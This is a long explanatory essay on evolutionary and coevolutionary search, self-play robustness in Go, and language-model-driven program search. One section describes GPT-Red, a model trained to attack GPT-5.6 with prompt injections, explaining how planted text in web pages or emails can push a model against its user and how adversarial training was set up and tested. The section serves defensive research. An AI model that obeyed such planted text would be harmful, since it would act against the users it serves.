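In every comparison, GRPO gave better first answers and the evolution strategy gave better coverage. But a method that changed nothing would also preserve coverage, and the evolution strategy hardly changed Qwen2.5-7B's scores, with pass@1 falling by half a point and pass@32 barely moving. The Llama result and the newly solved problems in Hayes and colleagues' tests are better evidence that the evolution strategy can add new answers.

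### What the model forgets

Evolution strategies change the weights far more than GRPO does, mostly in directions that don't matter for the task. Hoy and colleagues explain this as a random walk. After *T* updates with step size α and population size *N*, a model with *d* weights should be about α · √(*dT*/*N*) from its starting point. For their 4-billion-weight model, with α = 0.00075 and *N* = 30, the formula gives 87 after 100 updates and 173 after 400. They measured distances of 87.3 and 173.0, compared with 1.0 and 1.8 for GRPO.

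Researchers disagree about whether this drift damages other abilities. Abdi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown and tracked its accuracy on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose plausible endings to short passages. Accuracy stayed stable under GRPO, but under the evolution strategy it eventually fell by about 10% from its best value and kept falling after progress on Countdown had stopped. Hoy and colleagues trained their model on four tasks in turn and saw a milder loss. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% under the evolution strategy and rose to 78.3% under GRPO. The evolution strategy did better on a test of following instructions.

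Ba and colleagues found little forgetting, even though their models moved more than 40 times as far as with GRPO. They attribute Abdi and colleagues' result to overfitting on a small training set. That explanation fits the decline after the Countdown score had stopped improving, and Hoy and colleagues also found that 300 updates per task damaged earlier skills much more than 100 did. Even if overfitting is the cause, the drift isn't harmless, because every extra update adds to it whether or not the score is still rising.

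## What happens when the selector also learns?

A search with a fixed selector can stall when most of its candidates pass the same tests and fail the same few. Coevolution evolves the tests too, as a second population, and each population's fitness depends on how it does against the other.

The method became known through an experiment on sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed list of steps that each compare the values in two positions and swap them if they are in the wrong order. Five steps are enough to sort four numbers. They compare positions 1 and 2, then 3 and 4, 1 and 3, 2 and 4, and finally 2 and 3. For example, these steps turn 4, 2, 3, 1 into 1, 2, 3, 4.

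The fewest steps anyone had found for 16 numbers was 65 in 1962, 63 in 1964, then 62 and finally 60 in 1969. More than once, people believed the current record could not be beaten. Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving parasites improve simulated evolution as an optimization procedure*, tested how close evolution could get to the 60-step record.

Each candidate network was a list of 60 to 120 steps, scored by the share of sampled test cases it sorted correctly. In every generation, the better half of the 65,536 networks became parents, and they mated with near neighbours on a grid. Hillis started all the networks with the same 32 steps, which most of the best known networks share, so evolution had to find only the remaining steps.

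The best network from these runs had 65 steps, no better than the 1962 record. Hillis added a second population, the parasites. Each parasite was a set of 10 to 20 test cases and scored a point for every case that the network at its place on the grid failed to sort. With parasites, the best network had 61 steps, one more than the human record of 60. *Some comments on the structure of the best known networks sorting 16 elements* (2018) reports that this record still stood.

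The improvement from 65 to 61 does not reliably measure how much the parasites contributed. Hillis gives only the best result of each kind and calls the findings preliminary. The runs without parasites lasted up to 5,000 generations, while some with parasites lasted tens of thousands.

### Why moving tests help a stuck search

After a few generations, nearly every network sorted most of the test cases, so the tests did little to separate better networks from worse ones. Checking a 16-number network completely takes 65,536 tests, one for each string of 16 zeros and ones, because a network that sorts all of those sorts any input. If a network fails only 10 of them, a random sample of 15 tests has about a 0.2% chance of including one that it fails. Parasites that contain such a test score well and multiply, so the few tests each network faces are increasingly ones that expose failures.

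Changing the tests also helps the search escape local optima. In the runs without parasites, a few good but imperfect networks each took over part of the grid, and progress stopped. With parasites, the test cases that a common network fails score well and spread. The network's score then drops, and rarer networks with different flaws become more common. Hillis saw no sign of the runs with parasites getting stuck this way.

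When a selector changes during the search, old scores are not comparable with new ones. Even scores within the same generation may not be comparable, because two members may have met different opponents. Pairing every member with every opponent would make comparisons within a generation fair, but with 1,000 members on each side it takes a million contests per generation.

### How coevolution fails

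Rock-paper-scissors shows how a population can keep winning without improving. Suppose every member plays rock. A mutant that plays paper wins all its games, and its descendants take over. Scissors then replaces paper, and rock replaces scissors. Each new champion wins every game against the previous one, which looks like steady progress, but after three replacements the population is playing rock again. Against a fixed panel with equal numbers of rock, paper and scissors, every champion wins exactly a third of its games. This failure is called cycling, and it resembles the circling in the *xy* game.

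In disengagement, one population becomes so much stronger that every contest has the same result. *Substitution of the Fittest* (Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge, 2021) demonstrates this with strings of 100 digits, where the string with more 1s wins. Both populations, called hosts and parasites, start with all 0s. If mutation works the same way in both, they push each other up to 100 ones. In another run, a mutated digit became a 1 with probability 0.75 for parasites but 0.25 for hosts. Both populations climbed to about 50 ones by generation 150, and then every parasite had more 1s than every host it met. All hosts scored 0 and all parasites scored 1, so selection had no differences in score to act on within either population. The parasites drifted to about 75 ones and the hosts fell back to about 25, the levels mutation alone would produce.

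*Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security* (O'Reilly, Toutouh and colleagues, 2020) describes two further failures. Overspecialisation is when a candidate evolves to beat only some of its opponents. Forgetting is when a population can no longer beat an opponent it once could, typically because that opponent has died out and nothing rewards the skill any more. Pagie and Mitchell found evidence that even high-quality strategies from coevolution can lose generality. The two populations may also settle into a stable but poor balance, which *Rules of Engagement* (Cartlidge, 2004) compares to an ordinary local optimum.

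One remedy for disengagement is to stop rewarding parasites for winning every time. If a parasite wins a share *x* of its contests, a rule called reduced virulence gives it a fitness of

*f* = 2*x*/*v* − *x*²/*v*²

where *v* lies between 0.5 and 1. With *v* = 1, more wins always mean more fitness. With *v* = 0.5, the formula becomes 4*x*(1 − *x*), which is highest for a parasite that wins half its contests and zero for one that wins them all. Tests that are too hard then die out along with tests that are too easy.

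Keeping the populations engaged does not ensure that they find the best solution. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge compared a version that adjusts *v* automatically with their own method, which replaces the fittest members of the leading population with its weakest, and the weakest members of the trailing population with its fittest. Their method kept the populations engaged in all 50 trials for 38 of the 50 combinations of mutation bias they tried, while the older method did so for 12. But the two methods found the best possible host about equally often.

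### Archives of past opponents

The usual remedy for cycling and forgetting is to keep old opponents. In the hall of fame method, which Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew described in 1997, the best member of each population enters an archive every generation. New candidates then play archived opponents as well as current ones.

Rock-paper-scissors shows the effect of selecting against an archive. Suppose each new champion is whichever move scores best against the archive, with a win worth 1 and a draw 0.5. If the archive holds one rock and one paper, paper scores 1.5 and scissors only 1, so scissors takes over only after more papers have entered the archive. The champions still rotate, but each takes longer to displace, and over time the archive approaches equal shares of all three moves. No archive can produce a champion that beats everything, because the game doesn't have one. An archive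 helps most in games where some strategies are better all round.

A hall of fame grows with every generation, so playing against it takes more and more computation. Later archives keep only unique members that no other member outdoes in every respect, and are pruned as training goes on.

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, used an archive on a much larger scale. KDnuggets' *The Reinforcement-Learning Methods that Allow AlphaStar to Outcompete Almost All Human Players* (2019) describes its training as a league with three kinds of player, all of which begin by imitating human games:

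- Main agents, which training is meant to perfect, play against themselves and against every past player in the league.
- Main exploiters play only against the main agents, to find their weaknesses.
- League exploiters play against all past players, to find weaknesses that the whole league shares.

Each player periodically adds a frozen copy of itself to the league. When an exploiter does so, training can reset it to the version that imitates humans, so that it looks for a new weakness. The hall of fame holds only champions, so it would miss a player that beats the current main agent with one strange trick but might lose to everyone else. Such a player is still useful to train against, and the exploiters fill this gap.

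The finished program ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players, according to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. It played the full game under conditions that professional players had approved (DeepMind's *AlphaStar*, 2019). Such leagues need a lot of computing power. The *TStarBot-X* team (2020), which could generate games at only 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed, cut the number of main agents from three (one for each of the game's races) to one.

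A league still contains only the opponents that its own training has produced. KataGo, a Go program trained by self-play to a superhuman level, lost to opponents that other researchers had trained specifically to beat it.

### When coevolution is provably fast or slow

For a long time, nobody could prove how long a competitive coevolutionary algorithm takes, even on a simple problem. Lehre (2024), in *Runtime Analysis of Competitive co-Evolutionary Algorithms for Maximin Optimisation of a Bilinear Function*, first presented in 2022, gave such proofs for a version of the *xy* game played with strings of *n* binary digits. Let *X* and *Y* be the numbers of 1s in the two players' strings. Apart from a constant, the payoff is

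(*X* − β*n*) · (*Y* − α*n*)

One population tries to make this payoff large and the other tries to make it small. This is a maximin problem, which means finding the *X* whose worst possible payoff is highest. The answer is *X* = β*n*, because the payoff is then zero whatever the opponent does, while for any other *X* the opponent can make it negative.

The algorithm draws two random pairs, each with a string *x* from one population and a string *y* from the other. It keeps the first pair if its *x* scores at least as high against its *y* as the second pair's *x* would, and no higher than it would against the second pair's *y*. Otherwise it keeps the second pair. It then mutates both strings in the kept pair, and repeats these steps until it has filled two new populations.

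Lehre proves that this algorithm gets close to the solution in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*. The proof assumes that α is above 0.8, β is small, each population has at least 2,000 · ln *n* members, and mutation flips at most about 0.012 digits per string on average. For 100 digits, the bound exceeds 10¹⁵ evaluations, so it is more useful for understanding how the time grows than for estimating how long a real run takes. In Lehre's experiments, the algorithm found the exact solution for any α and β, which the proof does not cover.

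The same algorithm almost certainly takes exponential time to find the solution if mutation flips more than ln 2, or about 0.69, digits per string on average. This holds for every problem in which solutions are rare enough, not just for this game. Selection copies even the best string fewer than two times per generation on average, and a copy escapes mutation with probability of about *e*^−χ, where χ is the average number of flips per string. If χ exceeds ln 2, then 2*e*^−χ is below 1, and good strings disappear faster than selection can copy them.

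Evolutionary algorithms commonly use a mutation rate of one flip per string, which is above this limit. That rate did not harm the one-parent algorithm that set digits to 1, because it never discarded its best string, whereas Lehre's algorithm replaces every string in each generation. Neither theorem covers rates between 0.012 and 0.69.

### A problem that needs both sides to move

In *Overcoming Binary Adversarial Optimisation with Competitive Coevolution*, Lehre and Lin (2024) give a simple model of Hillis's experiment in which coevolution succeeds and ordinary evolution fails. A design passes a test if it has at least as many 1s as the test, and the result is only pass or fail. The goal is to find a design and a test that both consist entirely of 1s.

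Neither an easy test nor the hardest one would guide the search to a design of all 1s. If the test has ten 1s, every design with at least ten 1s passes, so selection doesn't favour further improvement. If the test has only 1s, every design except the perfect one fails, so selection can't favour the better of two imperfect designs.

The coevolutionary algorithm alternates between one design and one test. On each turn, it makes many mutated copies of one and keeps a copy that succeeds against the other. If the test string has ten 1s and the design string has nine, some copies of the design will have ten or more and pass. The test then needs more 1s to fail the new design, so the number of 1s in both strings increases over time. The algorithm needs many copies because, with too few, one string can get so far ahead that no copy of the other succeeds against it. The populations are then disengaged,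 and both strings change at random.

Lehre and Lin prove that this takes polynomial time if both strings start as all 0s and the number of copies grows faster than *n*⁴. In their experiments, far fewer copies were enough. With strings of 1,000 digits and 1,000 copies per turn, a rate of 0.6 flips per string worked best, and runs from random starting points took around six million evaluations.

They also prove that an ordinary evolutionary algorithm almost certainly takes exponential time when it treats the design and the test as one long string and rewards it whenever the design passes. This reward doesn't depend on how hard the test is, so any pair with an easy test already has the highest score. The theorem shows that the two sides need opposite goals. It doesn't show that coevolution is the better search method, because ordinary evolution would solve the problem easily if a person who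 knew the answer scored each design by its number of 1s.

### Digital Red Queen

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) combines an archive of past opponents with a language model that writes the candidates. It uses Core War, a 1984 game in which short programs called warriors share the memory of a simulated computer. The memory is a ring of typically 8,000 cells, and any warrior can overwrite any cell. A warrior wins by making its opponents crash, for example by writing an invalid instruction into a cell that an opponent is about to execute.

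A run starts with one warrior. In each round, the language model GPT-4.1 mini rewrites warriors, and the search looks for one that does well in a battle with all the earlier champions. The best one is added to the champions for the next round. At every moment of a battle, the surviving warriors share that moment's points equally. In a duel, a warrior that dies halfway through scores 0.5 and the survivor scores 1.5. The search uses MAP-Elites, with cells based on how many parallel processes a warrior starts and how much memory it touches. When Kumar and colleagues merged all the cells into one, the search did markedly worse.

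They first ran a single round against each of 294 fixed opponents, all warriors written by people. Together, the resulting programs beat or tied 96.3% of these warriors. But the individual programs were overspecialised, each beating or tying only 27.9% on average.

They then ran 96 series of several rounds, each starting from a different human warrior, and tested the champions against 317 human warriors. The average share of these warriors that a champion beat or tied rose from round to round. One of the examples they chose beat 80% and beat or tied 85%, but because it was chosen for its strength, it is little evidence of how the typical champion performs.

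Training against more past champions also reduced cycling. Kumar and colleagues found 77% fewer trios in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A when champions trained against up to ten past champions than when they trained against only the latest one. The share of human warriors that champions could handle rose even with only the latest champion as an opponent. Older champions may have helped there too, because every round used all of them as starting material.

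Separate runs also became more alike in behaviour. Kumar and colleagues described each warrior by its scores against all the human opponents, and these profiles differed less between runs as the rounds went on. The warriors came to fight in similar ways even though their code did not converge. The tendency is weak and shows only in averages over many runs. If the fitted curve is right, full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

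### Models that set their own problems

A language model can also play both roles, by writing problems and learning to solve them. R-Zero, which Chengsong Huang, Wenhao Yu and colleagues published in August 2025, starts with two copies of the same model. The challenger writes mathematics questions and the solver answers each one several times. The challenger's reward is highest when half of the solver's answers agree with the most common one, so it gets little reward for questions that are too easy or too hard. Reduced virulence with *v* = 0.5 rewards parasites similarly. The solver then trains on questions of medium difficulty, treating its own most common answer to each as correct.

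After three rounds, a model with 4 billion weights had gained about 6.5 points on average across a set of mathematics tests, with most of the gain coming in the first round. As the questions became harder, the share of training answers that were correct fell from 79% to 63%. The same model solves the questions and grades the answers, so it becomes less accurate at both as the questions get harder.

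Absolute Zero, which Andrew Zhao and colleagues published in May 2025, keeps one part of the selector fixed. Its model writes small programming puzzles, such as predicting a program's output, and a Python interpreter runs the program to get the true answer. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way gained about 10 points on average on coding and mathematics tests, without any puzzles written by people. The interpreter gives correct answers however hard the puzzles become, but relying on it limits the model to puzzles whose answers a program can check.

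## Does beating every training opponent make a system robust?

Self-play and coevolution produce systems that have beaten many opponents, but all of those opponents came from the same training. Go is a good game for testing how well such systems do against opponents from outside that training. Self-play has made Go programs far stronger than people, and an opponent can only place a stone or pass. Every training game is also played against an opponent that gains when the program loses.

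Most of the evidence concerns KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download. Its network suggests moves and estimates each side's chance of winning. A search then plays out the promising moves, and the network learns to predict the search's results. The amount of search is usually measured in visits, the number of positions the program examines before each move.

### An opponent trained against a frozen program

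In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained one network, the adversary, on games against a frozen KataGo network, the victim. The adversary started from random weights and learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to beat the victim, not imitate it. When it looked ahead, it ran the victim's network to predict the replies, which requires a working copy of the program but no access to its weights. An untrained adversary would lose every game to the finished KataGo, so it first played early versions, then later ones, and finally versions with increasing amounts of search.

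Training the first adversary took only 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass while behind on points, which let the adversary end the game. After Wang and colleagues added a rule forbidding such passes, the adversary lost all 1,000 games. They then trained a second adversary against the patched program, and it beat both the patched and original versions.

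| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the second adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware, so more search is not a practical defence. Training this adversary took just under 14% of KataGo's training computation.

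The second adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds and captures it. For most of the game KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and often corrects that estimate only one move before the capture. David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggests a reason in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. Whether a group survives depends on the empty points it encloses, and a rule of thumb based on the four corners around such a point usually predicts whether the point protects the group. The rule fails for groups that loop back on themselves, and networks seem to apply what works for ordinary groups to these rare ones.

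The adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, but even weak amateurs beat the adversary. These results form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Some researchers had argued that such cycles become rare in games like Go as players get stronger.

Without further training, the adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. People were much better at transferring the method. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. Other players have since used the method against several more programs, so the flaw isn't limited to one network.

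### Average and worst-case strength

KataGo looks much stronger in ordinary play. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1, but with a two-stone handicap in his favour in each game. Son, in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, values the handicap at about 18 points and quotes Shin as saying that people cannot beat AI in an even game. Even after winning, Shin was not confident that he could beat KataGo consistently with two stones, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). KataGo may also have been below its best, since a Go teacher interviewed in Lantz's *go lives* says that the organisers turned down some of its settings for handicap games.

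So the best player in the world needs a head start of two stones for a close match against the program, while an expert who knew about the rings could give the program nine. The first result reflects the program's average strength, and the second reflects its worst-case strength. If *w*(*B*) is the probability that a program beats opponent *B*, its average strength is the mean of *w*(*B*) over some collection of opponents, and its worst-case strength is the smallest *w*(*B*) over all possible opponents. If one opponent in 10,000 uses a method that always wins, the average falls by at most 0.01 percentage points, but the worst case is zero.

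A related measure is exploitability, which is how much better the best possible opponent does against a program than it could do against perfect play. Nobody can compute this for Go, which has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. Training an adversary gives only a lower bound. A successful adversary proves that a weakness exists, but training may miss a weakness if it is too short or starts in the wrong place.

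In theory, self-play could remove every such weakness. In some idealised versions, each new player is an exact best response to the mixture of all earlier ones, and in two-player zero-sum games the mixture approaches an equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit. KataGo instead plays against a copy of itself, which has the same blind spots. If the network wrongly rates a ring as safe, it does so for both sides, so the side that could capture the ring is unlikely to try. Such positions remain rare in the training games, and the network gets few chances to correct its mistake.

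Wang and colleagues point out that self-play removes the flaws that are easy to find by chance. It leaves the flaws that a player of the same kind doesn't find.

### Three defences

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the self-play games from hand-written positions in which the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023 the old adversary won none of 50 games against a network using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, for about half as long as its original training, and it won 47% of 400 games against the network using 4,096 visits. It still relied on rings, in a slightly different form.

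Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence after another year of training, along with two others.

The second defence was repeated adversarial training. In each of nine rounds, the researchers trained KataGo with 18% of its games against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. The final version beat all the earlier adversaries, losing only a few per cent of games to them when it used enough search.

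The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer. Wu had suggested that convolutional networks might evaluate groups by a local method that fails on large ones. The new program trained only on its own games and reached roughly the level of top professionals at 32,768 visits.

| Defence | Won by the original adversary | Won by newly trained adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions (December 2023) | 0% | 91% at 512 visits; 65% at 4,096 |
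| Nine rounds of adversarial training | A few per cent at most | 81% at 512 visits; 42% at 65,536 |
| Transformer | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

Where a row has two figures for new adversaries, each is for a different adversary. The 91% figure is for the only new adversary in the table that doesn't use rings. It gets KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, in a way that later brings a dead group back to life. KataGo's developers added examples of the newest attacks in February 2024, but a further adversary won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits.

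The defences made attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won 4% at 4,096. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the study by the research institute FAR.AI, reports that the adversary that won 65% against the December 2023 network won 27% at 65,536 visits. But the adversaries needed far less computation than their victims: about 6% of the victim's total for the adversary that wins the two stones, under 5% for the one that won 81%, and 26% for the one that won 42%.

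Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computation, and that the difficulty is defending against new ones. A person sees the different rings as minor variations and can handle them all equally easily. The networks learned each variation without learning the general idea. More rounds might eventually cover all the variations, but in the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them.

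The transformer result rules out convolution as the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself, because playing an opponent of identical strength and habits does little to make the network explore. They didn't test this directly, and a weakness of deep learning in general would fit their results equally well. Training against a league of varied opponents, as AlphaStar did, might help, but it takes more computation.

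Wu later reported that, with enough hand-made examples, KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. He still calls the underlying problem unsolved, because the size of the ring, the surrounding groups and their remaining free points combine in too many ways for examples to cover. KataGo has since released a transformer network, which AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* credits with significantly stronger analysis. But Tseng and colleagues' transformer remained vulnerable to ring attacks, so stronger analysis alone is no reason to assume that the rings no longer work against KataGo.

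### A decoder with eight input bits

The same sequence of attack, repair and new attack occurred in a much smaller system. A quantum computer makes frequent errors, and a decoder uses a set of check measurements to determine whether an error has corrupted the stored information. In *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning*, Ikeda (2025) froze a neural-network decoder and trained an attacker to change the decoder's output from "no error" to "error" by flipping as few measurement bits as possible. The attacker succeeded on 91.2% of test cases, usually by flipping a single bit, and most often the same one.

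Ikeda then retrained the decoder on these altered inputs. The original attacker's success rate fell to 16.2%, and accuracy on unaltered data fell from about 96% to 94.5%. A new attacker, trained from scratch against the retrained decoder, flipped a different bit in most of its successful attacks. Successful attacks that flipped the original bit fell by 96%, from 36,610 to 1,339.

The 96% figure compares two different attackers, and the second may have used the old bit less because it had found a better one. The raw counts also exceed the 9,206 test cases without explanation, and Ikeda gives no overall success rate for the new attacker, so the study doesn't show how much safer the decoder became. Not every success is clearly a mistake by the decoder, either. Its input has only eight bits, so flipping one produces another of the 256 possible inputs, and for some of those "error" may be the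 right answer. A researcher could check the decoder on all 256 inputs and find its worst case directly, which is impossible in Go.

### Training attackers and defenders together

The best evidence for adversarial training comes from language models. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained a model to find prompt injections, which are pieces of text planted in something a model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the model act against its user's wishes. OpenAI then used the attacking model to make GPT-5.6 more resistant to these attacks.

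One round of the training game works as follows.

1. The training program picks a task, a defender model, a place where the attacker may insert content, and a goal for the attacker.
2. The attacker tries out ideas on the defender and submits one final attack.
3. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, and the attacker scores zero for those.
4. The defender carries on with its task, with the attack in place.
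5. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing the original task. Reinforcement learning updates both.

In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow class of attacks, much like mode collapse in a GAN. Wallace and colleagues fixed this by training the attacker against many defenders, each resistant to different attacks. Because no single attack works on all of them, the attacker has to learn each defender's weaknesses. When trained against nine frozen defenders, an attacker found attacks for one that did not always work on the other eight.

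Training both sides together also avoided much of the forgetting seen in coevolution. Later attackers did better than earlier ones against almost every version of the defender. When Wallace and colleagues trained only the attacker, it did well against the defender used in training but worse against others.

Researchers compared three ways of training a small defender: against a fixed attacker, against a fixed attacker that could first try out attacks on the defender, and against an attacker that was also learning. The learning attacker produced the fastest gains and the most robust defender on tests using material kept out of training.

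The full-scale attacker, GPT-Red, used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model. GPT-5.6 then trained on its attacks, and the held-out tests gave these results:

- Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out whole datasets and the entire field of coding tasks. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these tests, and 89% in the best case.
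- When GPT-Red attacked the finished model afresh, in scenarios from a public competition, it succeeded in under 4% of attempts. The rate had fallen with each successive model since GPT-5.3.
- GPT-5.6 resisted every attack that people had written for that competition.
- On one hard category of attacks, resistance was 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1.

The last comparison overstates the effect of GPT-Red because the two models differ in many other ways. The experiment with small defenders better isolates the effect of a learning attacker.

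### What a held-out test can show

These tests are good evidence that GPT-5.6 did more than memorise its training attacks. A model that had only learned to recognise particular wordings would probably have done badly on coding tasks it had never practised defending. The tests also measure resistance to known methods, which is useful because many real attackers will reuse them.

But a held-out test measures only an average over the attacks it includes, and random sampling can bound only that average. The defended KataGo networks would have passed a similar test. One of them beat eight successive adversaries, then lost 81% of its games, at 512 visits, to a ninth kind that had trained against it. The human-written attacks are the weakest test in this respect, because people wrote them before GPT-5.6 existed and could not adapt them to it.

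GPT-Red's new attempts are a harder test because it could query GPT-5.6 and revise its attacks. But the Go adversaries also consulted the victim's network during play, and the original adversary still won no games against the repaired KataGo until it had trained against that version. The comparison is imperfect because a language model can change its approach far more flexibly than a Go network can. The closest equivalent to the Go experiments would be to freeze GPT-5.6 and keep training GPT-Red against it until GPT-Red's success rate stopped rising. Wallace and colleagues report no such run. In their smaller experiments, the attacker's success rate dropped each time the defender learned to resist a method, and rose again after further training led the attacker to a new one.

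## What changes when a language model writes the candidates?

A random change to a computer program usually stops it from running, so earlier attempts to evolve code needed a hand-picked set of mutations for each problem. A language model trained on human code can write changes that run and that follow patterns programmers use. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that puts such a model inside an evolutionary loop. FunSearch, since succeeded by AlphaEvolve, produced new results on open mathematical problems.

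### The FunSearch loop

One of those problems is to find the largest cap set for a given list length *n*. A cap set is a collection of lists of *n* digits, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different lists add up to all zeros. The lists are added position by position, keeping only the remainder after division by 3. With two digits, the lists 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a cap set. In 2023, mathematicians knew the exact maximum size only up to *n* = 6.

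A person supplies a skeleton program and the evaluator, which checks a collection and returns its size. The skeleton starts with an empty collection and repeatedly adds the highest-priority list that doesn't break the rule. The language model writes only the function that assigns priorities.

1. Draw two earlier versions of the function from a database, favouring high scores and short code.
2. Put both into a prompt, the worse one first, followed by the heading of a third version with no body. The language model writes the body.
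3. Run the new version inside the skeleton. Discard it if it crashes, takes too long or gives an invalid collection.
4. Otherwise, store it in the database with its score.

FunSearch never updates the language model's weights, so all the progress is in the database. To keep the database varied, FunSearch divides it into populations called islands. Every four hours it empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each from the best program on a surviving island.

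For *n* = 8, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 lists, more than anyone had found before. The lists made only of 0s and 1s form a cap set of 256. Only 4 of 140 runs reached 512, so a single run would very probably have missed it. On a related problem, every run beat the previous record.

FunSearch also evolved rules for packing items into bins as they arrive. A common rule, best fit, puts each item into the fullest bin that still has room for it. The evolved rules do this only when the fit is very tight, and otherwise choose a bin with more room, which avoids leaving small gaps that nothing will fill. On the test set with the smallest problems, best fit used 5.81% more bins than a theoretical minimum, and the evolved rule used 5.30% more. On the set with the largest problems, the figures were 4.94% and 2.47%, although FunSearch had evolved the rule using only problems of the smallest size.

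Romera-Paredes and colleagues list three conditions for FunSearch to work well: a fast evaluator, a score that rewards partial progress, and a program skeleton with one critical part left to evolve. AlphaEvolve relaxes the first and third. Its evaluations can take hours, and it can edit whole files with hundreds of lines, whereas FunSearch evolved 10 to 20 lines. AlphaEvolve also needs only thousands of samples from the language model, while FunSearch used millions.

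According to Novikov and colleagues, AlphaEvolve gives the language model a program to improve, several others as inspiration, and their scores. It can also add background such as research papers. The model replies with edits, each containing a passage to find and its replacement. The evaluator can run easy tests first and drop programs that fail them. The 2025 version used a fast model for most of the ideas and a stronger model for occasional better ones.

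In the best-known early result, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications of single numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64, and applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49.

### Searching for programs

The simplest way to look for a graph with many lines and no forbidden shapes was to change the graph itself, one line at a time. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve instead change a program that produces the graph. Georgiev and colleagues argue that this indirect approach can be worthwhile, even though each call to a language model takes vastly more computation than adding a line, because the search may need thousands or even millions of times fewer candidates.

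Many of the best mathematical objects have a pattern that a short program can express. One collection that FunSearch found contains 237,984 lists of digits, but the program that generates them has only a few lines. A search that changes a graph one edge at a time gets stuck among countless mediocre graphs. Most of these have no such pattern, so a search through short programs may never encounter them. A person can also read the program. Romera-Paredes and colleagues noticed a symmetry in one program, restricted the next search to symmetric solutions, and got a better result.

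Some problems have no neat solution, though, and for these a search that tests millions of candidates a minute is hard to beat. AlphaEvolve has a "search mode" for such problems, in which each program is a search procedure. The evaluator runs each program for a fixed time, perhaps 100 seconds, and scores it by the best object it finds. One slow call to the language model can therefore lead to millions of quick trials.

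Each procedure starts from the best object found so far. Early on, this favours procedures that explore widely, and later it favours ones that make fine adjustments. A procedure's old score therefore no longer shows how well it would do now, even though the evaluator's code is fixed. The resulting chain of specialised procedures is also hard for people to interpret.

In "generalizer mode", a program must solve the problem for every size *n*, and its score combines results over many sizes. Showing AlphaEvolve good solutions only for small *n* improved the results, apparently because this encouraged simpler ideas. Georgiev and colleagues got some of their most interesting constructions this way, including one for the finite field Kakeya problem that other AI tools then proved correct.

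### Sixty-seven problems

Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, and reported the failures as well as the successes. It matched the best known result in most cases, improved on it in several, and fell short in others. For some problems, the best known result is probably the best possible. Setting up a problem usually took a few hours at most. In most of the problems, the goal is to find an object that makes some quantity as large or small as possible. AlphaEvolve can only supply examples of such objects, not show that no better one exists.

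One of the improvements concerns the sum of two numbers drawn independently from the same distribution on an interval of length ½. The problem is to choose the distribution that makes the peak of the sum's probability density as low as possible. A uniform distribution gives a peak of 2. The best distribution previously known gave a peak of 1.50992, and AlphaEvolve found one that gives 1.5032. Another researcher then tried a range of optimisation methods and couldn't improve on it. The question is still far from settled, because the true minimum is only known to be at least 1.28.

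Georgiev and colleagues used this problem to test what affects the search. Runs with 20 parallel threads beat the old record much sooner than runs with two, but made more calls to the language model in total. A small model needed about twice as many calls as a strong one, but its price was 15 to 30 times lower, so it beat the record for much less money, only a few dollars. On a harder problem, the small model never reached the most elaborate constructions. Mixing a weaker model with the strongest one sometimes gave better results there than using the strongest alone, perhaps because the weaker model's suggestions added variety.

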